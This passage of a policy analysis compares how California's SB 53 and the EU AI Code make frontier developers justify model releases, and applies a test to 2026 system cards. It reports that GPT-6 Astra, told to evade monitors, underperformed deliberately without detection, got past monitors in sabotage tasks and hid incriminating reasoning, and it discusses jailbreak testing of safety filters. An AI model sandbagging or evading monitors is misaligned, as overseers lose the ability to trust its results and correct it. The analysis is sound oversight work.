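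From January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn what they contain, even in general terms.

### Penalties

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that:

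- fails to publish or send a compliant document;
- makes a statement that subsection (e) prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a report that lacks all four summaries counts as one violation or four.

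Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and would have to show that a required summary was missing or inadequate, that a statement was misleading, or that the developer had departed from its framework. A developer cannot be penalized simply because its reasons for a release were poor. SB 53's penalty section also does not provide for an order to delay or withdraw a model.

SB 53 leaves other state laws in place. The Attorney General has since sued OpenAI under two of them, on public nuisance and unfair competition, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

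### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone much further. The legislature passed the bill, also written by Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, assess it before deployment and hire an outside auditor. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

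Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to models not used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not reject binding standards in principle, and his veto message called for "proactive guardrails" and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

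The turn towards disclosure came more from the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, published in June 2025, focused on transparency, incident reporting and which developers to cover. The group compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also argued for transparency about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, so that the public could see "how developers justify decisions around model safety" as well as the developers' test results.

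Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, called the bill's approach "trust-but-verify". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the new version required a developer to publish its reasons for deploying a model if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk. The developer also had to publish the process by which it reached the decision and any limitations in the assessments it used.

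This duty disappeared within two months. At a second hearing on 11 September, the committee's chair said the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill since July (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The table compares the summer version of the bill, including amendments the committee proposed in July, with the law as enacted.

| Subject | Summer 2025 | Enacted law |
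|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release | The reasoning, the process and the limits of the assessments, if deployment would pose a catastrophic risk | No requirement |
| Outside evaluators | The results of their work, when and how much access they had, whether they were independent, and any constraints on them | A summary of how far they were involved |
| Framework | Described "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
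| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries |
| Audits | Annual audits by a third party from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* and prepared for the September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. It listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes but did not separately mention the duty to give reasons. The exception for good-faith statements was added in the same round of amendments.

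The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), dated 12 September, reprints a letter in which the Secure AI Project (another co-sponsor) and other supporters link the experts' recommendation on safety cases to subsection (c)(3). The letter evidently described an earlier draft, because (c)(3) in the amended bill was the rule about system cards. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September.

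The bill may have lost less than it seems, because the July duty applied only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk", and a developer would seldom admit that about a model it was about to release. Elsewhere in its July analysis, the committee described the condition as whether the model "could" pose such a risk, which would have covered many more releases. If the bill used "would", a developer could probably have avoided the duty by concluding that its safeguards had made the risk immaterial. Outsiders would want to check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

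The veto also affected who must publish the basic seven items. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that Wiener extended transparency reports to all frontier developers in response to Newsom's concern about small ones. This only partly addressed the governor's objection, because the basic report need not mention risk and the law still does not cover models trained with less computing power than frontier models.

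### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of the law argued that a statute should not prescribe technical standards in a field that changes so quickly. In the letter reprinted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Secure AI Project and its allies said the bill simply required companies to be open about the approaches they were using, which was a small burden compared with what they already did voluntarily. Under SB 53, a developer can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature to amend the law, and the state can still enforce the commitments in the developer's framework.

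Disclosure also requires fewer state resources than approving each model would. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff and about $2 million a year to handle incident reports, investigations and enforcement under an earlier version of SB 53. Judging whether a model was safe enough to release would have required technical specialists as well.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to an earlier draft of the law, arguing that detailed transparency reports could expose business strategies and show attackers where a model's safeguards were weak. The enacted law addresses much of this objection by requiring only summaries and permitting redactions.

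Others criticize the law as too weak. According to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way Requiring AI Companies To Follow Safety*, they say it gave up much of SB 1047's force and relies on mostly voluntary disclosures. The disclosures are in fact compulsory for the companies the law covers, but those companies choose most of the safety standards they report against. A developer with a permissive framework could release a dangerous model, describe its tests truthfully and still comply with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that the release itself was illegal.

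Flexibility is a good reason to keep particular tests or capability limits out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to drop the duty to explain a release, because a company can explain its decision whatever tests it uses. Legislators might have feared that lawyers would turn a compulsory explanation into boilerplate, especially with penalties for misleading statements. But the July version also asked for the limitations of the assessments, which are harder to describe in boilerplate because they depend on the tests the developer ran.

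## What would a reader need in order to retrace a release decision?

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 gives a standard for judging whether a developer has explained a release well enough for someone else to follow its reasoning. Courts and safety engineers have worked out such standards for other kinds of decisions.

### Reasons in administrative law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". It binds EU institutions, so it would cover a Commission decision to fine a developer but not the developer's decision to release a model. The American rules described below also bind only government agencies. The cases are still a useful analogy because in each, an outsider had to check a decision using what the decision-maker had written.

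The European Court of Justice said in its *Judgment of the Court of 2 April 1998*, usually known as Sytraval, that an institution's statement of reasons must disclose its reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", so that the people concerned can learn why the institution acted and a court can review the decision. The statement need not cover every relevant fact, and how much it must contain depends partly on the context. The Court reaffirmed the duty on 29 January 2026, according to Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters 36* (2026), a newsletter for EU staff.

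In Sytraval, a trade association and a security firm complained that France was giving illegal state aid to Sécuripost, a security company owned by the post office. Post office staff worked there on secondment, and Sécuripost paid no unemployment insurance contributions for them. The Commission admitted this but said no contributions were necessary, because the staff's status as officials guaranteed their jobs. That explained why nobody paid the contributions, but not why avoiding them gave Sécuripost no advantage over its competitors. The Commission also failed to respond to the complaint that Sécuripost could send staff back to the post office without paying redundancy costs. The Court found the Commission's reasons inadequate on both points and held that this was enough to annul its decision.

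The Court of Justice took a different view of some other criticisms. The lower court had faulted the Commission for not comparing Sécuripost's rents with those its competitors would pay. The Court of Justice held that this was an objection to the Commission's investigation, and that the lower court had confused it with a failure to give reasons. Whether an institution has explained its decision is a separate question from whether the decision was sound.

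In *Case C-41/93*, the Court annulled a Commission decision because the Commission had not explained why it thought some German rules met the conditions for an exception under the treaty. The Commission had given an almost purely formulaic statement, describing the rules in general terms and declaring that they qualified.

In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that courts must judge an agency's decision solely on the grounds the agency gave for it, and that the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at the theory behind them. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars had to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The majority held that it had not done so, partly because it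 had overlooked the difference between detachable automatic belts and ordinary manual ones. A separate opinion called the agency's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. Judges can therefore disagree about whether an explanation is missing a step.

### Safety cases

Newsom's expert group wanted AI developers to be open about their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Engineers also write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must argue that its own installation is safe, which is harder than showing that it followed a list of rules.

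In a safety case, the developer divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it does not create an unacceptable risk of a large cyberattack. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to help an attacker much, which would require test results and evidence that the testers had brought out its full capability. Or it could argue that safeguards will stop attackers from using the model's capabilities, which would require evidence from people who had tried to get round those safeguards. This structure lets a reader quickly see which claims lack evidence.

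Courts sometimes accept brief reasons because the people concerned already know the background. Most readers of a system card don't, so they need the kind of evidence a safety case contains, as well as what courts look for, an explanation of how the facts connect to the decision.

### The seven elements

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine laws that make developers disclose information about training data. For each goal of disclosure, such as protecting personal information, they work out what a developer would have to reveal to achieve it. If the law requires less, they call the difference a "specification gap".

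The same method works for release decisions. For a reader to follow the steps from the test results to the release, the developer has to provide seven things.

| Element | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Which risk the developer assessed, and the level at which it would require more safeguards or withhold the model |
| Results | What the model scored, on which tests and under what conditions |
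| Elicitation | How hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full capability, and how far the results could be wrong |
| Decision rule | How the developer got from the results to its conclusion, including the safety margin |
| Safeguards | What protects against the risk, and the evidence that it works |
| Decision-makers | Who decided, and what input they had from evaluators, governments or others |
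| Conditions for change | What new finding or event would make the developer reconsider |

The decision rule corresponds to the rational connection in State Farm. Information about the decision-makers helps a reader judge whether those who weighed the risk also had a stake in the launch. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code (Samwald et al.), a larger company is presumed to comply with that measure only if it assigns risk monitoring to an executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. The conditions for change let a reader test the reasoning against later events.

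Each element gets one of three marks. It is *stated* if the developer gives it in its account of the release or in a document the account refers to. It is *inferable* if a reader can work it out from the developer's documents and only one answer fits them. Otherwise it is *absent*. If the developer gives only part of an element, the weakest part determines the mark, so a test score without the test conditions counts as absent. Under this strict rule, an element can be marked absent even if the developer disclosed something about it.

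The marks do not add up to an overall grade, because a developer could state every element except the decision rule and still leave the reader with no idea why it thought the results were good enough. A reader can retrace the reasoning only if the threshold, results, elicitation, decision rule and safeguards are all stated or can be inferred. A developer that does not rely on safeguards can satisfy that element by saying so. If the developer leaves out the decision-makers or the conditions for change, the decision is harder to check, but a reader can still follow the argument for it.

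### An invented example

In this invented example, a company's published framework places a model in a cyber risk tier once it completes 50% of 200 hacking tasks. The company's new model completes 76 of them, or 38%.

This tier resembles one in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based on the EU Code and SB 53. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the template's cyber tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then check customers' identities before giving them access to advanced cyber capabilities. METR warns that the safeguards it lists may not be enough for the tier.

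The invented company suspects 38% is too low. When outside specialists tested its previous model, they got a score ten points higher than its own staff had, so it adds ten points for weak elicitation. It also expects customers to connect the model to better tools, which added five points to an earlier model's score.

| Step | Estimate | Position relative to the 50% tier |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 38% | 12 points below |
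| Plus 10 points for weak elicitation | 48% | 2 points below |
| Plus 5 points for later tools | 53% | 3 points above |

The company could get a different answer by combining the allowances differently. Engineers often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 points. The estimate would then be 49.2%, just below the tier. Simple addition is probably more appropriate, because the company expects both factors to raise the score and has no reason to think they would partly cancel out.

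The measured score therefore does not show whether the risk is acceptable. The company must either justify a smaller margin or treat the model as having reached the tier and show that its safeguards are good enough. Suppose it treats the model as having reached the tier.

Its framework provides that a safety committee decides on every release after reading the test results and any outside evaluators' reports. It also promises "appropriate allowances for uncertainty" but does not give their size. SB 53's publication rules, in *California § 22757.12* (2025), would apparently allow the company to publish this summary:

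> We assessed the model for catastrophic cyber risk under our framework. It completed 38% of our cyber tasks, below the framework's 50% tier. An outside firm did some of the testing. We allowed for uncertainty, applied the safeguards our framework requires, and concluded that the model met our conditions for release.

A justification that fully answered Measure 7.2 of the EU Code might read like this:

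> The model completed 76 of our 200 cyber tasks (38%). It had a command line, internet access and three attempts at each task, and our staff spent two weeks improving its performance. Outside specialists scored ten points higher than our staff on the previous model, so we add ten points for weak elicitation. We add five more for tools that customers may connect, based on their effect on an earlier model. This gives 53%, so we treat the model as having reached our 50% tier and do not rely on its score to justify the release. We rely on two safeguards. Only customers whose identity we have checked can use the model for advanced cyber work, and a filter blocks attack requests from everyone else. Outside testers spent 400 hours trying to defeat the filter and found two methods that worked. We fixed both weaknesses, and the testers found no others in a further 100 hours. At this tier, our framework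 permits a release only if testers cannot complete any of ten specified attacks through the public service, and they completed none after the fixes. The safety committee approved the release by five votes to one after reading the test results and the outside testers' reports. The dissenting member wanted a longer repeat test. No government gave us input. Our justification would no longer hold if someone found a reliable way past the filter, if someone stole the model, or if new tools brought our estimate to 70%, our next tier.

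The two accounts are consistent with each other, but they do very differently on the test.

| Element | Short summary | Full justification |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stated | Stated |
| Results | Absent: a score, but no test conditions | Stated |
| Elicitation | Absent | Stated |
| Decision rule | Absent: an allowance of unknown size | Stated |
| Safeguards | Absent: no evidence that they work | Stated |
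| Decision-makers | Inferable from the framework | Stated |
| Conditions for change | Absent | Stated |

The company released the model because outside testers had failed to get past the repaired filter. It had decided that it could not rely on the comparison between 38 and 50. Someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that the company released the model because 38 is less than 50. The summary mentions both uncertainty and safeguards, but a reader cannot tell from it which of them mattered.

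The full justification is an optimistic version of what the AI Office might receive, because it includes some details that Measure 7.2 does not expressly require, such as the committee's vote and the test conditions.

### How the two regimes compare

The table shows what each regime requires for the seven elements. The middle column applies only when the Code requires a signatory to publish summaries.

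| Element | EU Code: AI Office | EU Code: public summaries | SB 53: public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Measurable tiers for the four main risks | A summary of the framework | The developer's approach to thresholds |
| Results | All relevant results, with methods | A high-level description | A summary |
| Elicitation | Methods and uncertainties | No express requirement | No express requirement |
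| Decision rule | Criteria, justification and safety margin | No express requirement for the model | A general approach to reviewing results |
| Safeguards | All measures, their limitations and why they are robust enough | A high-level description | The general approach, and a summary of steps taken for the model |
| Decision-makers | How the developer decided, and outside input | No express requirement | General governance practices, and the extent of evaluators' involvement |
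| Conditions for change | Reasonably foreseeable conditions | No express requirement | No requirement for the model |

In Sytraval, the Court of Justice said a statement of reasons should serve both the people affected by a decision and the court reviewing it. The EU Code asks developers for reasons, but these go mostly to a reviewer, the AI Office, and largely not to the people affected. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information but not their reasons, so those people may receive only results and general descriptions.

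A developer that falls under both regimes could therefore give the AI Office a full justification and publish a summary of a few sentences in California. The AI Office could then retrace the decision and ask about any gaps, but an outside researcher could not retrace it. The developer could avoid this by publishing its justification, with sensitive details removed, in the system card it uses for SB 53, which neither regime prohibits.

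SB 53 does not require developers to give reasons for a release, but it would be unfair to call it a failure for that alone. In a finding at the start of *California SB 53*, the Legislature stated that it intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. A summary of test results creates some transparency. There is a specification gap only if the public is also supposed to be able to check whether the developer had good grounds for the release, in which case the gap is large.

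### Limits of the test

A developer could decide to launch for commercial reasons and write its justification afterwards, and a competent author would still include all seven elements. EU courts try to prevent this with public bodies by requiring them, in principle, to give their reasons together with the decision, and by not letting them supply missing reasons during a lawsuit. The rule in Chenery similarly stops a court from upholding an agency's decision on better grounds than the agency gave. But neither rule can establish that reasons given on time were the real ones. Drafts, messages and minutes from before the decision would be better evidence, but the public normally has only the finished account.

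The test also does not measure whether the reasoning is sound, and the invented justification contains a mistake. The company did not allow for sampling error. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the model's true success rate could be about seven points above or below the measured 38%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding seven points to the company's estimate would give 60%, still below the next tier at 70%, so its conclusion holds. A reader could find the mistake and check its effect only because the company disclosed the number of tasks and the size of its margin.

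Longer documents can contain much worse mistakes. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake if their earlier releases had caused no visible harm.

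A developer may have good reasons to withhold some information. Publishing the exact method that defeated a filter could help attackers, and publishing test questions could spoil the test for later models. EU law recognises a similar conflict between giving reasons and protecting business secrets. IEU Monitoring sets out the principle in a dispute over banks' contributions to the EU's Single Resolution Fund: the authority must protect other banks' confidential data, but cannot interpret secrecy so widely that it deprives the duty to give reasons "of its essence".

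A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a developer did anything wrong, and anyone applying the test should record whether the developer gave a reason for leaving something out. Often, though, a developer can provide the element without the dangerous detail. The invented company disclosed that outside testers had defeated its filter twice, that it had fixed both weaknesses, and that the testers then failed to defeat the filter in another 100 hours, all without describing either method.

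## What reasons do the reports published in California's first year give?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all published safety documents about their frontier models in 2026, the first year of SB 53. None of the documents discussed below is identified at the start as an SB 53 transparency report. SB 53 doesn't require such a label, but without one readers can't easily tell which passages the law required and which the developer would have written anyway.

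Anthropic makes this harder by having two safety frameworks, both listed on its Transparency Hub. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy from 2023. The Frontier Compliance Framework seems, from its name, to cover legal duties such as those in SB 53. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains the release decision under the voluntary policy.

### What appeared, and when

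Anthropic and OpenAI evidently met SB 53's deadline, which is the day of deployment. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 was online by 5 February 2026, the day the model came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the day of the model's release, and OpenAI's full system card (2026) begins with the same text.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April. On the same day, Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it had evaluated the model extensively before deployment, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, but it is unclear how that date relates to the model's release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only a month, February.

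Developers changed some of these documents after release. Anthropic's changelog for the Opus 4.6 card lists mostly small corrections to benchmark scores. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent could pose different risks from a chatbot. But SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a developer that builds a new product on an existing model can probably leave its report unchanged.

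Searches found no system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, and no separate framework report for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon, though these may exist. The missing Google reports matter because, according to Google DeepMind, its safety reports contain the full evaluation results and its model cards only summarise them. For the previous model, it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Argon's model card as updated on 13 October 2026. The page gives only the latest date for each card, so it doesn't show whether one was online when Google released the model.

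### How the developers state their conclusions

Meta gives the most explicit reason for a release. In its July report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) wrote that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk in every domain to "moderate or lower" and that "we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1". Before safeguards, the model had reached Meta's "high risk" threshold in some domains, apparently cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but the risk of loss of control was already moderate or lower. So under Meta's rule, it may release a model if no risk is above moderate once safeguards are in place.

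In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the original model, Meta promised "the evidence that informed our launch decision" and concluded that using the model within Meta AI, its own assistant, presented "acceptable levels of residual risks". The restriction to Meta AI is useful because it shows readers that the conclusion would not automatically cover a release in another form, such as access for outside developers.

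To check either conclusion, a reader needs to know how Meta distinguishes moderate risk from high risk and how it tested its safeguards. Without that information, the rule means only that Meta releases a model after labelling its risk moderate.

Anthropic wrote, "we have decided to release Claude Opus 4.6 under the ASL-3 Standard". ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a set of protections in the RSP against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic made this decision because it found that the model had not crossed either of two higher thresholds. A model reaches the first, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The second, CBRN-4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

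OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and continued, "Accordingly, we significantly strengthened our protections". This explains why OpenAI added safeguards, but not why it thought they were strong enough for a release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, uses a different kind of argument. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model whose alignment risk (the risk that a model itself pursues harmful aims) it had judged very low. It also found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and the EU Code allows something similar. However, if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may well be wrong about Opus 5 too. A model that is weaker overall can also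 be better at one dangerous task.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's models together, uses another rule. According to the investor site Webull, Anthropic found that its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the benefits of their current deployment outweighed the identified risks. Under such a rule, a company could accept more risk from a more useful model. To retrace the decision, a reader would need to know which benefits Anthropic counted and how heavily it weighed them against a small chance of catastrophe.

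### Cyber capability, from test score to decision

All five developers assess cyber risk, so it is a good risk to trace from test results to release. The table lists their results. A dash means that the table gives no figure or level, though the developer may still have published one. The scores come from different tests, so they cannot be compared between companies.

| Model | Cyber test results | Level the developer assigned |
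|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybench: 93% per attempt, about 100% within 30 attempts; CyberGym: 66% per attempt | None, because the RSP has no cyber threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench: 100%; ExploitGym: 42.4% | Critical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | — | Alert threshold reached |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | — | Apparently high before safeguards; moderate or lower after |
| Grok 4.20 | — | — |

**Claude Opus 4.6.** Anthropic tested the model mainly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Cybench is a public set of 40 such exercises. The model had a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools, and Anthropic counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. This measure is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 96% chance of solving the exercise. But Opus 4.6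 also succeeded on 93% of individual attempts at Cybench, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5, so its high score did not depend on repeated tries.

Anthropic described 58 exercises in five categories but reported results for only 49, of which the model solved 45. In four categories, it reported results for fewer exercises than it described. In the fifth, attacks on networks, it described four exercises but reported that the model had solved five out of five. The only explanation in the cyber chapter is that staff did not run three of the Cybench exercises because of infrastructure and time constraints. The missing results would probably not change the general picture, but a reader can't tell whether staff left out broken exercises or difficult ones.

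The network exercises matter most, because Anthropic treats them as key indicators of catastrophic risk. They come closest to a real attack on an organisation, which usually involves finding a way into one machine and then moving to others. Anthropic described four of these exercises, and none was harder than "medium", which means roughly one and a half to four hours of work for an expert. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can solve exercises up to this difficulty, but not whether it could solve harder ones.

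Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that it could no longer use them to track progress. Internal testing had also found signs of abilities that Anthropic had expected to appear later.

The RSP has no formal threshold for cyber risk at any safety level, so even a perfect score on every cyber test would not have required a higher safety level. Anthropic responded to the results by announcing new probes meant to detect misuse faster and saying it might block malicious traffic in real time. But in the cyber chapter it gave no test results for the probes, and it did not explain why these measures made the risk acceptable. Anthropic based its decision to release the model under ASL-3 on its findings on weapons and automated research.

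Anthropic also found that the model still failed many of the hardest and most advanced tasks, and it could have based a rule on that finding. A company might reasonably release a model while it fails such tasks and add safeguards once it passes them. Under such a rule, readers would need to know which tasks these were and how many the model had failed.

**GPT-6 Astra.** Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. By the time of the release, it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without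 a person guiding each step.

The overview contains no cyber scores. The two in the table come from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A reader could not conclude from either score alone that the model is at the Critical level, because OpenAI describes that level in words. A model that fails more than half of one set of exploitation tasks could still attack many well-protected systems.

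The scores are also weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with Astra. According to Android Central, OpenAI blocked exploit creation at launch and planned to let trusted users do more complex work later. OpenAI had announced before the release that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. So the case for release depends almost entirely on how well the restrictions work.

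OpenAI mostly compared Astra's safeguards with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that Astra was "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. But an improvement over the last model doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable. Suppose Sol let through 2% of attack requests and Astra lets through 1%. Astra would be twice as robust, but if it is also much better at hacking, the requests it lets through could do more damage in total. To show that the risk is acceptable, OpenAI would have to state what failure rate it allows for the safeguards at the Critical level and how often they actually failed.

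Another comparison has the same weakness. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model, so the difference could be a handful of flags or several hundred.

Google reported that **Gemini 3.1 Pro** had reached its cyber alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a web page that tracks changes in companies' documents. An alert threshold is an early warning below a "critical capability level", which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes as a level at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. This version of the framework came out two months after the model card.

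In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi noted that the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the same alert thresholds. He complained that Google had run the tests its framework requires but published only a quick summary, without details.

ConductAtlas also reports that Google was still deploying safeguards against cyber and weapons risks. If so, the case for release probably depended largely on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google's rule, as the tracker quotes it, refers to an "acceptable safety buffer". A reader would need the model's score and both levels to judge how much of that buffer was left.

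In the introduction to its **Grok 4.20** report, xAI promises to describe its methods and results for cybersecurity, weapons and harmful manipulation under its own framework. It also explains that the model can run as one agent or as several working together. This matters for elicitation because several agents might complete an attack that one agent could not, so a reader would need to know which mode produced each score.

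The next table applies the seven-element test to cyber risk in the Opus 4.6 card and the Astra overview. The marks for Opus 4.6 are based on Anthropic's account of its release decision and its cyber evaluations. OpenAI refers readers to the full system card for more information, so the marks for Astra apply only to the overview.

| Element | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra overview |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Absent: the RSP has none for cyber | Stated |
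| Results | Stated, with unexplained differences in the totals | Absent: no cyber scores |
| Elicitation | Absent: methods given, but not how far the scores may fall short | Absent |
| Decision rule | Absent | Absent: no standard for adequate safeguards |
| Safeguards | Absent: no results for the new probes | Absent: no failure rates |
| Decision-makers | Stated | Absent |
| Conditions for change | Absent | Absent |

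The strict marking doesn't reflect how much more Anthropic disclosed. An outside specialist could learn a good deal about Opus 4.6's hacking abilities from its 213-page card. But neither document specifies what cyber result or safeguard failure would have stopped the release.

### Where the developers do argue

Anthropic's reasoning about automated research at Opus 4.6's release is much easier to follow. Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to rule out that the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, and the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. On a set of research tasks, the model scored 0.61. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out the threshold.

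Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The detailed account, much later in the card, shows that they did not all agree at first. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who disagreed with the majority, and reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

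Almost a third of the staff had therefore answered yes before the follow-up. Anthropic doesn't report asking the other 11 whether they had understood the question, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of yes answers. Anthropic also hadn't decided beforehand how many yes answers would count against the model. These are serious weaknesses in the evidence, and readers can find them because Anthropic published the original answers.

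Anthropic also admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have blocked the release. At that level, the RSP required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic chose to write a report of that kind anyway.

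Anthropic published that report on 10 February, five days after releasing the model. In it, the company argues that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own autonomous actions is "very low but not negligible". The report does not cover threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, so it does not fill the gap in the reasoning about hackers who misuse the model.

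The reasoning about weapons is less well supported. Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models on a range of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and its mistakes still led to protocols that would not have worked. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but said the finding was less clear than it would like, partly because it had restricted access to information about likely attackers.

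*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, agreed with the release but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for a later model. This seems fair for automated research. A process that relies on tests to show a model is too weak has to change when the model passes them, and the opinions of 16 colleagues are a poor replacement.

Thresholds can also change between releases. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic later reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help attackers, but now covers only those that can substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, so it is harder for a model to reach. He noted that Anthropic called this a revision in the RSP but a clarification in the system card. Someone who read only the card could conclude that a later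 model had passed the same test as an earlier one.

OpenAI also made an argument about an unfavourable finding, that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, or chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. This weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on.

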